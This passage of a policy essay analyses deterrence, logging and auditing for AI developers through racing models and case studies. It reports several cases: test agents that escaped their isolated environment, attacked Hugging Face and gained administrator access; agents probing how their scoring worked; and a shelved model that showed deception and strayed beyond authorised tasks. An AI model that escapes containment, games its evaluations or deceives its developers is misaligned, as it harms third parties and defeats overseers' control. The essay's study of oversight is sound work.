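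A log can raise p, which is the threat, and it can also raise x by showing each company that the other finished its tests. This reassurance is a second function of detection. It has no counterpart in Becker's condition, where the company's gain from a violation is fixed. The table uses the probabilities of punishment from the earlier examples and sets S at 10.

| What the log improves | p | Expected penalty | When a company is careful |
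|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.08 | 0.8 | Never |
| Proof | 0.144 | 1.44 | If it is more than 56% sure of its rival |
| Detection, now certain | 0.16 | 1.6 | If it is more than 40% sure of its rival |
| Both | 0.288 | 2.88 | Always |

In the first row, a company still does slightly better by cutting corners, with 3.2 instead of 3, even when it knows its rival is careful. If the prize for cutting corners alone were 40 instead of 4, the expected penalty would have to exceed 37 for mutual care to be stable. This is the race objection again, and more information about the rival does not resolve it in a single round of the game.

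The rival must also learn something from the log to be reassured. No company will let a competitor read its test results, but an auditor could publish a short statement that the company has finished the tests its framework requires. That might not reassure a rival that suspects the tests are too easy.

Good information about rivals can also encourage unsafe conduct. If the log shows that a rival skipped a test, a company that had been careful because it trusted its rivals to be careful now has a reason to skip its own. If a regulator finds a violation but takes two years to punish it, other companies may copy it in the meantime.

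### When rivals can react

Companies release models repeatedly, so a careful company can respond to a careless one. Suppose two companies play the game every month without any penalty, and each will cut corners from then on if it discovers its rival doing so. The company that cuts corners first gains an extra 1 a month until its rival finds out, then loses 1 a month afterwards. If it values each month 5% less than the month before, cutting corners is worthwhile only if it can stay hidden for more than about 13 months. A company that expects the race to end soon might value each month 20% less than the month before, in which case about three months of secrecy is enough.

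Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, worked out a much fuller version. Two firms choose how fast to develop their technology while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of the safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The model has no fines, but the risk of disaster produces the same three ranges as the penalty in the simple game. Racing is stable when the risk, summarised as a single rate, is at most

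(1 − g)α,

and keeping pace with the safety research is stable when it is at least

(1 − g)(α − β),

where g is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the firms can only race when the risk is below 0.5, and racing is no longer stable when it is above 1. Between these values, either pattern can last. In one example from this middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396, against 0.3448 if it races too. The difference is only 1.5%, but it is enough to keep both of them racing.

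In the model, a firm that can hide a new AI system until release can build a lead before its rival reacts. For some intermediate levels of disaster risk, mutual restraint then lasts only if the delay between building a system and revealing it is short enough. No amount of openness sustains restraint when the risk is very low, and firms can restrain themselves despite the secrecy when it is very high. Requiring developers to declare large training runs within days would shorten the delay, and such runs are among the easiest things to log.

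Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper *Racing to Ruin* (2026) assumes that a firm that stops developing can never restart, and that its rival learns it has stopped only after a random delay. In the model, firms always stop if they would learn of a rival's stopping quickly enough, but may race until disaster is certain if they would learn of it slowly. When each firm only partly trusts the other to behave rationally, however, a moderate improvement in detection can make things worse, because each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Further improvement restores the incentive to stop. At least in this model, a logging regime only somewhat faster than today's reporting might therefore do harm.

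### What kind of information

Other models suggest that what the companies learn about each other matters a great deal. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known one, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises. In it, several teams differ in ability, and each can trade safety for speed. The fastest team wins, and its level of safety determines the chance of a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. The three researchers found that disaster becomes more likely as the teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities.

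For example, suppose two teams care only about winning. Each has an ability drawn at random between 0 and 1 and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its ability minus its safety. If neither team knows any abilities, both do best to choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If they know both abilities, the weaker team gives up all safety to stay in the race, and the stronger team can choose only as much safety as its lead in ability without falling behind. That lead averages one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67%.

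This seems to contradict the finding that hidden progress makes restraint harder. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model choose once and cannot react to each other, so they can use information only to judge how much safety they must sacrifice to win. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm can respond when another accelerates. Both results are compatible with a log that shows rivals whether a company finished its tests but not how well its AI model performed. They conflict on whether companies should reveal capabilities, and the better guide on that question probably depends on whether a developer that falls behind still has time to respond.

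Reassurance also depends on the auditor's incentives. *Both eyes open*, the earlier model of high- and low-quality regulators by Paolo Bova and colleagues, assumes that companies and private auditors gradually adopt whichever strategies have the highest payoffs. If the government pays auditors only for the violations they catch, companies adjust their conduct to the auditors' effort, and the auditors lose their reason to improve, much as in the inspection game. Bova and colleagues recommend paying auditors unless they miss unsafe conduct they should have caught. An auditor paid this way has a reason to make its clean reports credible to rival companies.

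### Rules as a way to trust a partner

Reassurance can matter between business partners as well as between rivals. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for a hospital. Both can pay to make the product safer, and they share the revenue, which rises with safety. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety, and the model assumes that everyone complies.

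In the simplest case Laufer and colleagues consider, the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the developer raises safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it further to 0.5. If the regulator requires only the specialist to reach 0.49, the developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist has to make up the difference. Safety falls slightly, to 0.49, and the specialist loses nearly all its profit. They prove that some weak rule of this kind backfires whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. But if the regulator requires 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the specialist, safety doubles and both earn a third more than without regulation. Both gain because the rule commits each of them to the extra effort they would have liked to promise the other.

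The finding that minimum standards can backfire may depend on the model's simplicity. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) includes several competing specialists and finds that minimum standards increase spending on safety whether they apply to the developer or to the specialists. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks, and neither model includes a race between developers or a chance of escaping detection. Both models are therefore more relevant to the EU's rules for deployers than to a frontier developer's decision about unsafe conduct.

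These models show which conclusions follow from which assumptions. They are not evidence about actual companies, and nobody has measured the payoffs of a real AI race.

### What the companies say

Several developers describe their own position as the middle range of the game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Later that year, according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would only change who leads, and that a credible slowdown would require leading developers in several countries to verify that the others had stopped. Fortune (2026) reported that in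 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI down if necessary.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for government help coordinating a treaty with China to slow AI development. He also welcomed federal safety requirements and independent auditors. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) quotes him as saying that companies don't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law to begin.

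These statements are weaker evidence than they look. In the two-company game, both companies do better when both are careful than when both are careless, whatever the penalty, even when each would cheat. A company could therefore sincerely want an agreement and still break it. A promise to slow down if others do also requires nothing of a company until the others slow down. And companies may have other motives for inviting regulation. Vice President JD Vance said their requests felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse."

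Actions that require a sacrifice are more informative. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, without waiting for rivals to do the same. The evaluators are to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents, much as a logging regime would. They had begun work by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). However, the commitment does not limit the pace of development. Amodei's plan leaves such limits to coordination among companies and governments, and the November essay calls an outright pause infeasible and undesirable.

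Felstead (2026) points out that competition law may obstruct such coordination, because rivals who agree to delay their products can look like a cartel. A public rule that an auditor checks at each company separately would probably raise fewer problems, because the companies would not have to agree with each other.

### Rivals outside the regime

A company needs reassurance about every serious rival, including those whose logs nobody can check. Suppose it has three domestic rivals and is 95% sure that each is careful. If one careless rival does as much damage as in the two-company game, the company's choice depends on the chance that all three are careful, which is 86%. At an expected penalty of 1.44, the company is careful because that chance is above the 56% it needs. If it also faces a foreign developer that it is only 50% sure is careful, the chance that all four are careful falls to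 43%, and cutting corners is again the better choice.

Raising the expected penalty above 2 would still keep the company careful, whatever its rivals do. Leaving rivals unmonitored therefore weakens the company's reassurance that they will be careful too more than it weakens the threat of the penalty. But a careful company with a careless foreign rival gets a payoff of 0 in the game, and it will tell legislators that it is at a disadvantage.

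New York's law and the EU's also cover foreign developers that offer their models there, but a developer that stays out of both markets escapes both laws. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns, and warns that the least cautious may determine the outcome. Most of the 72 were probably too far behind to influence when a frontier developer releases a model.

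Belief in an international race can also weaken enforcement at home. "Whoever wins AI wins," President Trump told reporters in September 2026. Officials who agree may hesitate to fine a company they expect to win the race for their country, and p would then stay low no matter how good the company's logs were.

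## What happened when AI developers and deployers fell short

Some American officials have acted against AI companies despite belief in an AI race. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. The suit is one of the few recorded cases in which someone accused an AI company of breaking a promise or a rule and others could see what followed.

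The record can't show how much detection deters. It has no comparison group of similar companies that faced a lower chance of detection, and it omits every violation that nobody noticed. Counting known violations can also rank companies in the wrong order. Suppose one developer keeps no logs and commits 20 violations a year, of which outsiders discover 2. Another would also commit 20 without logs, but it keeps them and commits only 10, of which outsiders discover 8. The second developer commits half as many violations but has four times as many on record. The cases are more useful for showing who found the problem, what consequences the company faced, and whether it then changed its conduct.

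### Promises to the White House

In 2023, the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased model weights, and reporting publicly on what the models could and couldn't do. The White House set no penalty for breaking the commitments and created no system to monitor compliance.

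Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked the commitments against what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. A company earned a point for each indicator its documents satisfied. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company largely controlled its own score.

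The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% (25 of the 30 indicators) and Apple lowest at 13% (4 of 30), though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

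A company that took every precaution but published nothing would score zero, the same as one that did nothing, so a zero doesn't mean that a thief could easily copy the weights. Some signatories hardly develop models. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had promised only to take precautions, not to publish evidence of them, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security secret. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies disclose how they meet future commitments in a form that others can verify. The federal accord of September 2026, also voluntary, adds outside auditors.

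The study can't show whether the promises changed anything either, because it has no scores from before 2023 and the companies might have tested their models anyway. The scores also don't measure safety. OpenAI published the most evidence of its precautions in 2024 but lost control of its own test agents in 2026, and none of the 30 indicators covers how well a company contains a model during testing.

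### Three releases without risk tiers

Under California's SB 53, a company that breaks its own safety framework can face a fine. In May 2026, OpenAI published the framework that the law requires, called the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It has risk tiers for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to Forlini, OpenAI committed to placing each new model in one of three tiers for each danger and to taking different precautions at each tier.

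The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' safety policies, looked for these tiers in the safety reports on OpenAI's next models and found none. In September, it accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times, with the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, a separate internal policy, and had given Astra that policy's highest rating for cyber risk. But the Midas Project pointed out that the framework contains no assessment of loss of control, the danger the Hugging Face break-in had just illustrated.

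Anyone could find this gap without logs or an inspector, because OpenAI had published both its promise and its results. It is harder to tell whether the missing tiers made any model more dangerous. OpenAI may have studied loss of control without assigning a tier, or its staff may have kept using the policy they knew. A regulator who favours persuasion could ask the company which happened, then press for the missing tiers without going to court.

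The maximum fine is $3 million if a court counts each release as one violation, or $12 million, about two hours of OpenAI's revenue, if it counts each of the 12 missing tiers. Either sum is probably much larger than the cost of assigning the tiers, so a company that expected to be fined would save money by complying. The fine looks trivial only when compared with the gain from an early release, and OpenAI would have had to delay its models only if a tier had required precautions that weren't ready.

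The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first OpenAI model to reach "high" cyber risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards against misalignment, which means a model deceiving its developers or working against their intentions. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it had no evidence this one could. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported. After the July break-in, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly introduced the same safeguards, according to another Fortune article (2026).

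A company that writes its own rule can also explain afterwards what the rule meant, which is easier than changing its conduct. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a consistent pattern of commitments that "seem to give way" when they conflict with a release. Commercial pressure makes that plausible, but the organisation looks for broken promises, so its findings can't show how often companies delayed a release to keep a promise.

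### How the Hugging Face break-in came to light

About 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July 2026. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face got in touch days later. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents were escaping. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May.

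OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). The two companies may have searched their own records after hearing of OpenAI's case, or decided to disclose their incidents before somebody else did. Either would be a small example of general deterrence through publicity, as happened at American workplaces near those that OSHA named in press releases. The only evidence for this is the timing.

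OpenAI then invited three outside investigators, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. Hugging Face had concluded that the agents were trying to obtain the answers to the test, but after reading the agents' reasoning, METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. An investigator with access only to the damaged systems could hardly have told these two aims apart.

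The investigators depended on OpenAI for everything they saw. The company first gave them two days on its premises and then invited them back twice, for six days in all, partly because they had reported that the data were incomplete. Even the larger dataset lacked a small fraction of the agents' communication and activity. The investigators also had too much data to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". A regulator with a few specialists would face the same difficulty with a large developer's logs.

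OpenAI also limited the scope of the investigation. It covered the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the incident. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR states that the report notes every removal that was important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It also admits that some of its editing decisions reflected a concern that companies might stop inviting outsiders in.

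The investigation therefore produced detailed evidence about the agents but very little about the managers. A penalty can influence only the managers, who decided to run the test and how closely to watch it.

### An incident outside the reporting rule

On 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law, according to Mission Local. Ziosi describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, but in this case the evidence came from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures.

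Late amendments to SB 53 had also reduced what the public could learn about internal models. According to a California Assembly analysis, developers no longer have to publish risk assessments of the models they use internally, and instead give the state confidential summaries. Some of the agents in the July attack ran on an internal OpenAI model.

On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major AI developer to ask for a stronger law. It wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. According to The Next Web, it defined these as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and put that organisation's confidential information at risk. This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but apparently not an attack on the developer's own systems, such as the one described in California's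 complaint, in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI. The company also asked for stronger security throughout a model's development, but a duty to protect a system would not by itself require a developer to report a break-in.

The request shows that exposure changed OpenAI's public position within about a month. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI changed its conduct, because a company gives up little by supporting a law if it expects legislators to act anyway and the law will also bind its rivals.

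### California's subpoena and lawsuit

On 4 August, a coalition of state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and asked it to preserve its records. The coalition had 15 members, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They had to ask because OpenAI held most of the evidence. If the company had been depositing the root hashes of a tamper-evident log with an outside party, investigators could at least have detected any later deletions from that log.

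California opened its own investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on the 30th. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, describes news reports from about the same time suggesting that the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, would probably escalate its inquiry. California sued on 16 November. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the state accuses the company of stonewalling its investigation. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

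OpenAI told the state's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both numbers count the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed at most a third of them. Even the higher number includes only the incidents OpenAI knew about, and the company learned of the attack on Hugging Face from the victim.

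The suit relies on two laws much older than SB 53. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and close monitoring that it didn't provide. The second is public nuisance law, which forbids interfering with rights that a whole community shares. The state argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. A company can reduce its exposure to a deception claim by promising less, but that would do little to protect it from a nuisance claim. If the nuisance claim succeeds, developers will have a reason to prevent incidents that SB 53 doesn't cover.

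The state is seeking $2,500 for each proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law by each defendant, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each, the penalties would total $400,000, or about four minutes of OpenAI's revenue. But courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations of this law and a related one. If a court found a million violations in OpenAI's statements to customers, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion for each defendant.

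The state has also asked for restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to end the practices and the nuisance. An order that delayed the testing of new models could cost OpenAI far more than the $400,000. OpenAI can still contest the allegations, and rivals can't yet estimate the penalty.

The lawsuit came four months after the attack, which is fast for such a case. The EU's AI Office has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but it does not appear to have announced any fines by early December. It is too soon to conclude that it won't use the power, since its parent body, the European Commission, opened proceedings against the social network X under a different law in December 2023 and took two years to fine it €120 million.

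OpenAI promised changes well before California sued. In a report on 26 August, it said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. The Next Web reports that it was also rewriting its safety rules. Exposure alone therefore seems to have prompted a response, although the company also knew by then that several states were considering legal action. To show that the response worked, OpenAI would have to publish how many tests it runs and how many go wrong. Otherwise, a fall in incidents could just mean that it was running fewer tests or noticing fewer escapes.

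### A model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the problems included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

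OpenAI's decision was much like the one about the Monday release, and it chose to wait. It had found the fault through its own tests, and SB 53 does not forbid releasing a model merely because it is dangerous. If releasing sooner brings in 1% of a week's revenue, as in the earlier example, each week of waiting cost OpenAI about $9.6 million. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

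The case shows that a developer will sometimes give up a release because of its own findings, but several motives could explain the decision. OpenAI was under investigation over the July attack, so another incident would have been unusually damaging. Its managers may also have cared about the risk regardless of any penalty. A model that deceives its users or does things they haven't authorised is also a poor product, so releasing it could have driven customers away. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if a test revealed a danger only to people who aren't its customers.

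If a regulator could see every bad test result, releasing a model despite one would be riskier for the company, but the company might also run fewer tests. For now, the public hears mainly about tests that led a developer to cancel or delay a release. If another developer got similar results and released its model on time, it may never have disclosed them.

### Turbines under a thermal camera

Pollution from AI companies' power plants can also do harm. In 2024, xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok and is now part of SpaceX, opened a large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. It powered the centre partly with gas turbines, which emit nitrogen oxides and other pollutants. xAI had no air permit for the turbines, but the county's health department said temporary turbines didn't need one for the first year. In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines.

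The Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit legal organisation, had the site photographed from the air that spring and counted 35 turbines. The mayor of Memphis said that only 15 were in use. In April, the centre published thermal images showing at least 33 of the turbines giving off heat. The heat from a running turbine is hard to hide, so the images settled the dispute without the company's records. They provided an inexpensive independent check, much as an electricity bill can be used to check a training log.

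The consequences were mild. In June 2025, the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice that it intended to sue xAI under the federal Clean Air Act. In July, the county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines, with limits on their emissions. xAI removed many of the others, but the local chamber of commerce had already announced that the company would remove turbines as it gained access to the electricity grid. The company might therefore have removed them even if nobody had photographed them.

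xAI then used the same approach a few miles away. It installed turbines without permits in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data centre, and state regulators accepted that these were temporary too. In January 2026, the federal Environmental Protection Agency made clear that such turbines need permits. The following month, the news organisation Floodlight published thermal images of more than a dozen unpermitted turbines still running. Mississippi approved a permit for 41 turbines in March, and the NAACP sued over the site in April.

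Near-certain detection in Memphis did not stop xAI from running unpermitted turbines in Southaven. This looks like displacement across a state line, though xAI may have chosen the site for its land and existing power plant. More likely, detection failed to deter the company because exposure had done it little harm. It had obtained the electricity it needed months before it could have had a permit, and both authorities eventually approved turbines. As with methane leaks, outsiders could see the pollution clearly but couldn't impose a penalty. The legal uncertainty also mattered, because local officials had told xAI that it was complying. A fine for breaking a clear rule might have worked better in Southaven, but these events don't show whether it would have.

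### Hiring software in New York City

New York City has one of the oldest laws on how deployers use AI. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check those tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tools. The auditor compares how often a tool selects people of each sex and race. For example, if it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30/40, or 0.75.

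For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit results and notices to candidates. They found audit results at 18 employers and notices at 13. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions, and each employer judges whether its own tool does. An employer that posted neither document may therefore be breaking the law, may use no such tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't apply. The researchers called this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell these possibilities apart.

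An employer may also have a reason not to publish its audit even if the law applies. American regulators have long treated an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so an employer that publishes 0.75 gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. Jennifer Arlen described the same problem in companies that monitor their own staff. The few published audits are therefore probably not typical of the tools in use.

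The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints. An audit by the New York State Comptroller, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), found that the department had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in the law's first two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints, three-quarters of the calls didn't reach the right place. The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one violation, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

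Complaints are a poor way to detect violations here because rejected applicants usually can't tell that software made the decision. Employers are supposed to tell applicants in a notice, so an employer that breaks this rule also makes a complaint less likely.

An employer can be fined up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day counts separately. Using an unaudited tool every day for a year could cost $546,500. But suppose that 10,000 employers use such tools (an invented number), and that the department reviews 32 of them a year and recognises one violation in 17. Even if every recognised violation led to the full fine, the expected penalty would be only about $100, far less than the price of an audit. If the department recognised every violation among the employers it reviewed, the expected penalty would rise to about $1,750. If it also reviewed a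 tenth of all employers, the expected penalty would be about $55,000.

The case is therefore one of the clearest in which better detection could matter more than a heavier fine. However, there is no earlier period or similar city with stricter checks to compare it with, and some of the auditors' 17 cases may turn out to be lawful. Mandatory logs would help only if the law also made clear which tools it covers, because an employer that has decided its software is exempt from the audit would presumably decide it is exempt from the log too.

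## Who checks the record and what follows from it

New York State's auditors rechecked companies that New York City had reviewed under its hiring-software law and found far more possible violations than the city had. Two reviewers of the same log of AI tests could differ just as much in what they find. The log deters a company only if the reviewer reports honestly and somebody acts on the report.

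### Auditors whom the polluter pays

The best evidence on honest reporting comes from Gujarat, the Indian state where extra inspections achieved little. Since 1996, many of its most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which visits three times, measures pollution and sends the readings to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

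Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

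Under the old system, 29% of the readings falsely showed a plant within its legal limit, often only just within it. The reform reduced these false readings by 80%, to about 6% of all readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

The plants' water pollution then fell by 0.3 standard deviations on average. For organic waste, one of the pollutants, that would be a drop of about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit of 30. Air pollution did not change detectably.

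Almost all of the improvement from accurate audits came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This is probably because the regulator rarely imposed severe penalties for smaller violations. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or ordered its electricity cut off in over 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases when readings were less than 1.5 times the limit.

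The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped by itself. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the measured fall in pollution. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and back-checkers might start to collude over a longer period. They tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

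A regulator could apply the back-checks to AI by having a second evaluator repeat a random fifth of an auditor's tests on the same version of the model. This would expose an auditor who invented results. It would be less effective against an auditor who chose easy tests, because the second evaluator would get the same reassuring results unless it could choose its own tests.

### Other ways to reward a monitor

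Paying auditors from a central fund may not be enough if the company can reward them in other ways. In 2016, China's environment ministry hired six firms to run its air monitors. The ministry chose which firm worked in each city and paid all the costs, so city governments had no say over either. But a city could still buy other services from the firm that monitored its air.

*Strategic Capture of Monitors*, by Raymond Fisman, Yongxiang Wang and Naide Ye, shows that many cities used contracts to influence the firms that monitored their air. The chance that a monitoring firm won a contract from a city it monitored rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After such a contract, the city's reported level of fine particles fell by 6%, while satellite data showed no change. Officials also became 44% less likely to penalise polluters near the monitors, compared with polluters farther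 away. The three economists trace the extra contracts to cities whose leaders still hoped for promotion. None of the six monitoring firms made the equipment on the list the economists checked, which is evidence against an innocent explanation such as compatible equipment.

An AI company can reward an auditor with consulting work, jobs for its staff, early access to the next model, or free use of its current models. METR has accepted free use of models from OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that audit firms keep auditing separate from consulting, disclose their financial ties, and wait before hiring from a company they audit or letting staff move there. It also recommends that no firm depend heavily on one client. In other fields, the usual warning level is 10% or 15% of a firm's fees coming from a single client. An auditor whose only clients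 were six frontier developers would exceed that level, since each would provide 17% of its fees on average.

### How much the auditor can see

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which state how far outsiders can rely on an audit.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What may escape notice | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Versions of one system, for testing; a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
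| 2: moderate | Months | Samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and computing use; interviews with staff | Undeclared training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | All models, systems and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | The same, with tamper-evident logs throughout and inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

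Suppose the company with the Monday release stopped its biological test after 40 of 100 tasks and told the auditor that it had finished. At level 1, the auditor would mostly rely on the company's account, although its own tests might reveal the danger. At level 2, the auditor would repeat some of the company's tests and read the release records, so it would discover that the test was unfinished if that test was in its sample. At level 3, the auditor could watch the company make the release decision.

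Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they judged levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. They reserve tamper-evident logging across a company's whole infrastructure for level 4, but a log of only tests and approvals needs much less technology. Such a log would help a level 2 auditor, who could pick entries at random and know that nobody had changed them since the company lodged the root.

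A log may still leave things out, and a company may refuse to show them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Such a refusal would then count against the company even if the auditor never found out what it was hiding.

The levels also differ in who pays. From level 3 upwards, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. At lower levels the company may pay, provided the fee doesn't depend on the findings, but Brundage and colleagues admit that this is insufficient because an auditor may still hope for future work. They list insurers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator as alternatives, without choosing between them. An insurer has a reason to want accurate results, since it pays for accidents. But it pays only up to the policy's limit, so it has little reason to care how far the cost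 of a disaster would exceed that limit.

Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that already assess AI models and would gain business from more audits. This is a reason to be careful with their case for auditing, but not with their warnings about auditors' independence, which go against that commercial interest.

### Who would choose the checker

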